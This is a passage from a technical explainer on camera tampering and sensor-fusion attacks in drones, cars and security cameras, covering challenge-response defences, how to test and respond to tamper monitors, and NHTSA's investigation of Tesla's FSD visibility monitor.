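*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on this matching step. It uses two lights, one of which looks brighter in the left image and the other in the right. The software treats them as a single object and calculates a false distance. With lenses 12 centimetres apart and lights one metre apart at a distance of four metres, the predicted false obstacle is 0.43 metres away. Another version of the attack uses a lens-flare ghost in each image. This error cannot occur with a single-lens camera, because there is no second image to match.

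The researchers created false obstacles for a DJI drone from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. The drone reacted only to obstacles closer than 6 metres, which limited the useful range at night to 13 metres. In flight, it stopped even though the pilot was directing it forward, and it drifted off course in a mode that steers around obstacles. It was flying at only one metre per second, two to three metres above the ground. The daytime tests took place at 4,000 lux, which Man and colleagues measured at dusk, and the researchers expect the attack to fail in stronger daylight.

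The researchers also tested an Intel RealSense camera, which can project an infrared pattern and calculate distance from how surfaces distort it. The false obstacle appeared with this second method switched off and remained in every test with it on. The attacking light probably washed out the pattern, so the same light disabled both methods. The researchers thought lidar might defeat the attack but did not test this.

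Scratches on one lens of a stereo pair can also create a false obstacle, as He and colleagues showed. A better check would examine the two images separately before matching them. In the version with direct light, each lamp was much brighter in one image than in the other, which is unusual for a real object several metres away.

### How fusion dilutes a false reading or passes it on

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Khan, Islam and Hasan distinguish early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data before the software looks for objects, from late fusion, which merges the objects detected in each sensor's data.

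Suppose a scratched lens makes a car 20 metres away seem 26 metres away, while radar measures the distance correctly. If the software gives the camera 20% of the weight, the combined estimate is 21.2 metres, and most of the error disappears. If the camera gets 80%, the estimate is 24.8 metres. Real systems use more complicated rules, but Zhang and colleagues also say in their review that the error continues through the system if the attacked sensor dominates the fusion.

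The camera often dominates when a model combines it with other sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving scenes, using eight kinds of disturbance for the camera and three for the radar. The camera disturbances included blur like that from a dirty lens, motion blur like that from sound attacks on image stabilisers, and distortion from an added lens.

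Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded both tasks even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar did less harm, especially to object detection. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' reliance on detailed camera features, while the sparse radar readings pass through filters and confidence weights. Some fusion designs search the image for objects first and then attach radar readings to them. If the image doesn't show a pedestrian, such a design may have nothing to attach the pedestrian's radar reading to.

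The test shows that a buyer cannot assume radar will correct the camera. It used simulated disturbances and no lidar, so the finding may not apply to every fused system. The manufacturer should keep each sensor's result separate so that a monitor can compare the results before the software merges them.

Only seven of the 48 studies in Khan, Islam and Hasan's review examined attacks on sensor fusion, and three of those disturbed just one sensor. The review includes one study of objects that misled camera, lidar and radar together, and another of false lidar readings designed to stay consistent with the camera image. Many papers on single-sensor attacks recommend fusion as a defence, but the reviewers found no evidence in them that it would stop the attack. Xiao and colleagues likewise conclude that fusion cannot completely defend against weaknesses in sensor hardware.

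### When two sensors agree on something false

If an attacker can make a camera and a second sensor detect the same false object, their agreement may make that object more convincing. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false camera and lidar data to 400 recorded driving scenes. They counted an attack as successful when the software reported the intended object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

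| False object | Accepted | Average confidence when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 |

The overall rate of 85.5% assumes that the attacker has succeeded against both sensors. On a road, the two deceptions would have to match in position and arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other while the car was moving. The figure also doesn't show how much the attack on the camera contributed. The detector, PointPillars, was designed to find objects in lidar data, and one of the paper's illustrations shows a false pedestrian appearing after lidar points were injected.

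An attacker may not need the sensors to agree. Peri and Wool point out that driving software often reacts to a confident detection from a single sensor, because missing a real obstacle could kill someone. Under that rule, every added sensor makes it harder to hide an obstacle but gives an attacker another way to fake one. Requiring the sensors to agree has the opposite effect.

### Challenge and response

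A system can also test its camera by making an unpredictable change and checking whether the image changes as it physically should. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, developed this idea for sensors that send out energy and measure what returns. The sensor varies its signal at random. An attacker has to detect each change before imitating the response, and no physical device can do that instantly. The researchers tested the method on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed, and on radio-frequency tag readers.

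An ordinary camera only receives light, but the system can vary the camera's settings, and if the camera has its own lamp, the lighting too. The table shows what should happen to a pixel with a raw level of 100, assuming that each pixel receives light from only one source and that auto-exposure doesn't react during the test.

| Source of the pixel's level | Exposure time halved | Camera's own lamp off |
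|---|---|---|
| Ground lit by the camera's lamp | 50 | 0 |
| Steady light from another lamp | 50 | 100 |
| Short pulse from another lamp, within the exposure | 100 | 100 |
| Replayed recording | 100 | 100 |

Varying the camera's exposure can reveal a pulsed light or a recording, but not a steady lamp, because the lamp's light changes with exposure exactly as the rest of the scene does. Switching off the camera's own lamp can reveal all three, although a neighbour's security light gives the same result as an attacker's light. Neither test would reveal a smear on the camera's dome.

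#### Where researchers have tested it on cameras

Peri and Wool built a version for a camera in a Kia Niro test car. For each frame, their system asked the camera for a randomly chosen image width and checked the width of the frame it received. With eight possible widths, a false frame of fixed width has a one-in-eight chance of matching any one request. The camera sometimes applied a request one frame late, so the check accepted either of the last two widths. The expected detection rate was therefore

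(7 ÷ 8)² ≈ 77% per frame

and the measured rates were between 69% and 75%. With only two widths, they were below 20%. The longest undetected run with eight widths would have lasted 0.2 seconds at 20 frames per second, whereas the researchers estimate that a false stop sign must persist for about 2.6 seconds to stop a car. They had recorded at 5 frames per second and extrapolated.

The defence also distorted signs pasted into part of a frame, because the pasted rows no longer lined up. It needed no new camera and removed at most 14 of the 1,936 columns. But an attacker who can read the width requests can prepare a false image for each width. The check also does nothing against false light, because a genuine camera delivers a dazzled frame at the requested width. Peri and Wool suggest varying gain or exposure as well, but did not test it. (Varying the start of each frame against stripes, as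 described earlier, makes an attack harder to aim but doesn't check a response.)

The closest tests with light are in face recognition. In *Face Flashing* (2018), a screen shows a random sequence of images while the camera checks how their light reflects from the user's face. *Aurora Guard* (2021) does something similar by varying the colour and brightness of a phone screen at random. A real face reflects the light differently from a photograph or another screen. These methods work at close range. The same screen would light a person 10 metres away only one four-hundredth as strongly as a face half a metre away, so a yard would need much stronger lighting.

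*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes how to put a code in room lighting. Special LEDs change their mix of colours in a way people barely notice but a camera can record. The code can reveal that a video was not filmed in the expected place. The lights must change no faster than half the camera's frame rate, or 15 times per second for a camera that records 30 frames per second. A yard with white lamps could use the same principle to detect replayed video, but it would need new lamps and software to check the code.

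The main drawback of varying exposure or lighting is poorer frames. If a 25-frame-per-second camera switches off its lamp for one frame each second, the detector loses 4% of its night images. Cameras are also slow enough that an attacker with a light sensor could notice the change within a millisecond and respond during the same 40-millisecond frame. The attacker's reaction delay, which protects Shoukry and colleagues' sensors, therefore protects a camera much less.

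### The dispute over camera-only vehicles

Some developers rely on cameras alone, while others add radar or lidar. These sensors can help against tampering because they measure distance without using the camera. A smear on the camera, an altered tone table or a lamp that lowers the camera's exposure does not change a radar reading. Radar also works in darkness, glare, rain and fog, so it can support the car during accidental faults as well as attacks.

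One argument for using only cameras is cost. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe cameras as inexpensive compared with radar and lidar, and DoubleStar adds that size and price make both unattractive for drones. Adding sensors also produces more conflicting readings. If radar shows an obstacle where the camera shows a clear road, the car must either brake for what may be a stray reflection or ignore what may be a pedestrian.

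Attackers can target the added sensors too. Of the 48 studies in Khan, Islam and Hasan's review, 17 attack cameras, 17 attack lidar and seven attack radar. However, the reviewers note that attacks on lidar and radar usually assume more knowledge of the system, while many camera attacks work without any.

The case for an independent distance sensor is stronger for hidden obstacles and false distances, provided that the software doesn't let the camera overrule it. The case is less clear for false obstacles, because a car that brakes when any single sensor detects something is easier for an attacker to stop. Radar and lidar help little with traffic lights and the wording of signs because they don't record colour as a camera does. A map can confirm that a stop sign belongs at a junction, but not whether a light is red. To check the light's colour, a car needs a second camera, whether or not it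 has radar or lidar. The second camera should preferably have different optics and an infrared-cut filter, and the car's software needs to report when the two cameras disagree.

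## Testing the monitors and responding to alarms

A monitor protects a system only if it detects the fault, warns in time and prompts someone to act. An acceptance test checks this before anyone relies on the monitor. The cheapest order is to state what the monitor should detect, inject faults in software, repeat the worst cases on real hardware, test the monitor against ordinary nuisances, and finally have someone try to evade it.

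### Stating what the monitor should detect

The scope should list each fault, how severe it must be to trigger an alarm, and how soon the alarm must follow. For the yard camera, one line might read "report within 60 seconds, by day or night, any mark on the dome that makes the person detector miss more than one in ten walkers". This defines severity by how many people the detector misses, which matters more to the site than the number of pixels affected.

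Ma and colleagues sort conditions into faults their detector should report, faults outside its scope, nuisances it should ignore, and ambiguous cases, such as an object close to the lens, that need an on-site trial. A buyer can ask any supplier for a list with the same four categories.

In a strict test, a clip counts as tampered if a fault within scope occurred at any point in it. It counts as clean only if someone has reviewed the whole recording or has a reliable record that nothing happened. Suppose ten of 100 clips contain a fault and the monitor finds six. If the tester assumes that every clip without an alarm is clean, the four missed faults are counted as correct results, and the measured detection rate rises from 60% to 100%.

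A monitor that detects 20 faults out of 20 could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, because a monitor with that rate would detect all 20 about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 independent trials without a miss.

### Injecting faults in software

Software can easily add the same fault to thousands of recorded frames. Possenti and colleagues released an open-source toolkit for this in November 2026, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They group the causes of faults into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Each routine imitates the symptom of a fault in the recorded data, at one of four levels of severity.

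The toolkit adds faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames, and labels every frame with the kind of fault, its severity and the part affected. The tester can therefore measure the delay before an alarm as well as the detection rate. If a burst starts at frame 300 and the alarm comes at frame 345, the delay at 30 frames per second is 1.5 seconds.

It helps to run the monitor and the person detector on the same faulty frames. These results are illustrative:

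| Severity | Faults that raise an alarm | People missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% |

The problem is at level 2, where the detector misses a third of the people and the monitor usually raises no alarm. The faults the monitor misses at level 1 hardly matter. An average detection rate of 54% would not show this difference.

The test should also trigger every type of alarm at least once, because some combinations of settings disable an alarm without an error message. Ma and colleagues' detector has one threshold for reporting a sudden change in brightness and another for ignoring changes so abrupt that they are probably harmless. If the second threshold is no higher than the first, every jump large enough to trigger the main scene-change alarm also suppresses it. Requiring two jumps in a row causes a similar problem, because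 a picture that changes once and then stays the same produces only one jump, so the main alarm never goes off.

Faults added to a recording leave the exposure log unchanged, so they cannot test a monitor that relies on it. Possenti and colleagues illustrate their routines on recorded driving data but do not measure how closely each one reproduces the output of a real broken camera.

Another kind of software test bypasses the images and alters what the perception software sends to the driving software. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) calls these false outputs hallucinations. It opens with the example of an insect on a rear camera that appeared as a giant fly in the car's all-round view.

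Of 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 included a false report. Collisions became significantly more likely when the software missed objects, had a blind region, reported objects at the wrong angle, invented objects or delivered its information late. A sixth type of error, linear drift, brought vehicles closer together without a statistically significant rise in collisions.

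This method shows what happens after a monitor has failed to stop an error. It cannot test the monitor because it leaves out sensor noise and failures. The results also come from one type of junction, so the ranking of errors could differ on a motorway. Anyone choosing a similar tool should check that it can add false objects. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some earlier tools calculate errors from objects already in the simulation, so they can hide or move a car but not create one.

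### Repeating the worst cases on real hardware

Recorded frames cannot reproduce how real light passes through the lens, triggers auto-exposure and goes through the ISP. Kühr and colleagues, who ran the laser and HDR experiment described earlier, built their open testbed in Munich from about $70 of hardware. It saves each picture before and after the ISP. Both versions come from the same exposure, so any difference between them comes from the processing, not from a change in the scene.

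One of the testbed's programs compares two images, as a whole or in a chosen region, and another runs an object detector on them. A tester could photograph a scene through a clean cover and a smeared one, then check whether the ISP increases or reduces the smear's effect on the detector.

The testbed's camera module, lens and ISP differ from those in a finished product. Its connector accepts other modules, so a manufacturer can attach its own sensor, but a buyer with a sealed security camera usually can't.

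| Tool | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Possenti and colleagues' toolkit | Symptoms in recorded camera, lidar and radar data | The reaction of auto-exposure, and the physical cause |
| Nascimento and colleagues' framework | The effect of false reports on driving | Images, so also the monitor |
| Kühr and colleagues' testbed | Real light, optics, exposure and image processing | The product's own lens, ISP and firmware, and the vehicle's reaction |

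The last hardware test therefore has to use the installed camera. In the yard, staff can fit the camera with a spare cover that has a smear or a removable film on it, and shine an ordinary torch at the camera from places the public can reach. They should repeat each test by day and by night while a colleague walks through the view. Site tests should not use lasers, which can damage sensors and eyes. If the software and hardware results disagree, the hardware results should decide whether the monitor passes.

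### Testing ordinary nuisances

Next, the monitor runs on the working camera while its alarms go only to the tester, who records the cause of each one. The trial should last several weeks and include rain, low sun, headlamps, insects, a parked lorry, routine cleaning and many switches between day and night mode.

Firmware updates can change the trial's results. Kühr and colleagues note that many car sensors already reduce the flicker of LED lamps, often with proprietary methods. If an update alters that processing, a street lamp that caused no problems before could start to produce bands in the image, so the tester should repeat the relevant part of the trial.

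### How to read a false-alarm figure

Ma and colleagues' detector for covered lenses and sudden scene changes raised no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours of untampered video, though nine hours is a short test.

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

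upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

For a 9.09-hour test, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.33 false alarms per hour, or about eight a day per camera. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out a rate that would soon lead a guard to ignore the alarms.

The same formula gives the length of a useful trial:

| Highest acceptable rate per camera | Camera-hours needed without a false alarm | Time with one camera |
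|---|---|---|
| One a day | 72 | 3 days |
| One a week | 504 | 3 weeks |
| One a month | 2,160 | 90 days |

If false alarms occur, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one alarm, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Ten cameras can collect 2,160 hours in nine days, but those days may all have the same weather, and a storm can trigger alarms on every camera at once. A trial in July also gives little evidence of how often fog will cause false alarms in November.

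The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on how many cameras the site has. One false alarm per camera per month is hardly noticeable with a single camera, but an airport with 3,000 cameras would get about 100 a day.

Many papers report false alarms as a share of frames, which can make the same evidence look much stronger. At 25 frames per second, 9.09 hours contain about 818,000 frames. The upper limit on the false-flag rate is then below four per million frames, but that still allows up to eight false alarms a day if each flag triggers an alarm.

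A per-frame rate also doesn't show how often the guard will get a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of frames from a camera recording 25 frames per second, which is 90 frames an hour. The guard gets one alarm if a spider caused all of them in a single 3.6-second run, but could get 90 if they are scattered. Buyers should ask for the number of false alarms per camera per day, counted after the software groups flagged frames into events.

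The number of notifications depends on how the software groups frames into episodes. Ma and colleagues' detector sends one notification per episode, and a single clean frame ends the episode. A fault close to the threshold could therefore flicker between flagged and clean, triggering a new notification each time it is flagged again. Requiring several seconds of clean frames before an episode ends would prevent this.

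Per-frame detection rates can understate how well a monitor works. A monitor that flags only 40% of the frames while a lens is covered for ten minutes has still detected the tampering. The useful figures are the share of tampering events detected and the delay before the first alarm.

### Testing an adaptive attacker

None of the faults used in the tests so far were designed to evade the monitor. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it, so in the last test the tester receives the thresholds, the logs and, if possible, the source code. The tester then looks for the most harmful change that raises no alarm.

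The threats the site operator has chosen to defend against should determine what the tester may do. If the operator is worried about people in the street, the tester may use light from the street but may not open the housing. The supplier and the operator also need to agree beforehand how long the tester may search, since a tester who cannot defeat the monitor in an hour may succeed in a week.

Several weaknesses described earlier make good starting points:

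- changes too slow for a sliding reference to notice
- marks just short of the alarm threshold
- tampering while the monitor is suppressing alarms, for example during a switch to night mode
- faults that affect two monitors in the same way
- repeated false alarms that lead staff to switch the monitor off

The tester should report the worst harm that any tampering caused without raising an alarm. Suppose the tester tries 40 marks on the yard camera's cover and 31 raise an alarm. With eight of the other nine, the person detector still finds nearly everyone, but with the last it misses 60% of people. An attacker would use that last mark every time, so the result to report is the 60% miss rate, not the 78% detection rate.

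After the supplier fixes the weakness, the tester has to search for attacks again from the start, because repeating the old attack shows only whether the monitor now detects that one. When He and colleagues retrained a depth model on simulated scratches, for instance, a new search found scratches that fooled it about as badly as before.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

The response plan should be written before the monitor goes live and should name a person for each step. In a car, software has to carry out the first four steps within seconds.

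1. **Confirm the alarm.** Check a few more frames and a second source, such as another camera or radar. Set a time limit, because a blinded camera may never provide clearer evidence. If the limit passes without an answer, treat the alarm as real.
2. **Rely less on the camera.** An empty picture no longer means an empty road or yard. The software should treat the affected area as unknown, but it can still act on a pedestrian that the camera does detect.
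3. **Warn someone who can act.** The message should state what to do, such as "take over now" or "check the gate in person". A warning that says only "camera degraded" leaves the driver or guard to work out the rest.
4. **Reach a safe state.** The car increases its distance from other vehicles, slows down and, if the driver doesn't respond, stops where it is least dangerous. At the yard, a guard watches the gate or locks it.
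5. **Preserve the evidence.** Save raw frames from before and after the alarm, the exposure log, lens telemetry, firmware versions and the results of any authentication checks. Do this before restarting the camera, since a restart may erase its memory.
6. **Inspect the camera.** Photograph it, then clean it and measure again as described earlier. If the optics are sound, check the settings, firmware and network.
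7. **Establish the baseline again.** Once the inspector has signed off the repair, record new normal readings and inject one fault to make sure the monitor still works.

The fifth step works only if the camera is already storing raw frames when the alarm comes. A raw frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels at 12 bits per pixel takes about 3.1 megabytes, so one minute at 30 frames per second takes 5.6 gigabytes. A camera with less memory could keep every raw frame from the last few seconds and one per second from the minutes before.

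### How far a car travels before the driver brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) when glare hides the road ahead. The monitor waits for five suspicious frames at 30 frames per second, the system takes one second to alert the driver, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. These times and the braking rate are illustrative.

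| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five suspicious frames | 0.17 s | 5 m |
| Alerting the driver | 1 s | 30 m |
| Driver's reaction | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| **Before braking begins** | **2.67 s** | **80 m** |
| Braking to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |

The car needs 155 metres in all to stop. If a stationary vehicle is 100 metres ahead when the glare begins, the driver starts braking 20 metres from it, and the car hits it at about 26 metres per second.

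Waiting for five frames uses only 5 of the 80 metres, so removing that check would save little. The check also wouldn't filter out much glare, because a harmless reflection that lasts a second fills 30 frames in a row. But waiting two seconds to avoid such false alarms would add another 55 metres.

A better option is to let the car start slowing while it alerts the driver. If it slows at 3 metres per second squared during those 2.5 seconds, the total stopping distance falls from 155 metres to about 113. Gentle slowing is also less dangerous than hard braking if the alarm is false.

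The reaction time is the least certain figure. Nascimento and colleagues note that people who have to take over from automation often respond late and become less vigilant. A driver looking at a phone may need several seconds to respond, and the car travels 30 metres each second.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road continuously. It requires the vehicle to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. If the driver ignores the request to take over, the vehicle normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency stop procedure, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds, which it could not do safely if it depended on a single blinded camera.

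UN Regulation No. 151 requires systems that warn lorry drivers of cyclists beside them to switch themselves off and inform the driver if ice, snow, mud or dirt stops the sensors from working properly. Neither regulation applies to cars sold in the United States.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the widely used camera monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers in time. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras to see the road. The crashes under investigation involved natural conditions such as glare and airborne dust, and NHTSA does not allege that anyone attacked the cameras.

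Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when camera visibility was too poor. After four crashes, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility and estimates that 2,410,002 vehicles had FSD.

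On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead to a recall. By then it had narrowed the suspected defect to the monitor, which allegedly fails to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver appropriately. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and raises the number of vehicles to 3,203,754. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

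In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's replies, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

#### What the update might have changed

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to NHTSA's report closing the preliminary evaluation, Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. The update apparently would not have affected the other six. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated monitor. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which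 cars had received it.

Tesla has also said publicly that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for test results and for an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Those tests should include light strong enough to saturate the sensor, because a saturated pixel has already lost its detail.

The nine crashes don't show how often the monitor fails, because a driver who gets a good warning and brakes in time usually has no crash to report, and NHTSA was still asking for the mileage driven with FSD. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant ones. Other manufacturers can avoid that problem by storing the monitor's state with every crash record.

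#### The questions about timing

On 2 July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. One asks for the time between these events:

- the obstruction comes into view, and the system recognises it
- the system recognises it, and decides whether to keep driving
- the system first detects it, and alerts the driver
- the system alerts the driver, and switches itself off

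Any manufacturer could measure these intervals in an acceptance test and compare them with its time budget. For each crash, NHTSA also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the car's speed when it hit.

According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why, and what tests it had done on drivers' ability to respond. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent message on the screen. NHTSA also asked Tesla to comment on its publicity, including a post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Such publicity could make drivers less ready to intervene.

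NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and how each change affected the number of real problems the system missed. Raising an alarm threshold to stop unwanted braking can easily make the monitor miss more glare, so a supplier should always report the number of false alarms and the number of missed problems for the same version.

#### Where the case stands

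Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the details of individual crashes, the design of the alerts and the changes to reduce unnecessary braking. The question about the four time intervals kept its original deadline. In early December 2026 the investigation apparently was still open and had not led to a recall.

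Tesla has said little in public about the findings. It did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the March upgrade, according to Bloomberg's report in Transport Topics. Much of what it has told the regulator is confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought similar protection for material about eight incidents. If Tesla also requests confidentiality for its answers on timing, outsiders may never learn how many seconds of warning the drivers had.
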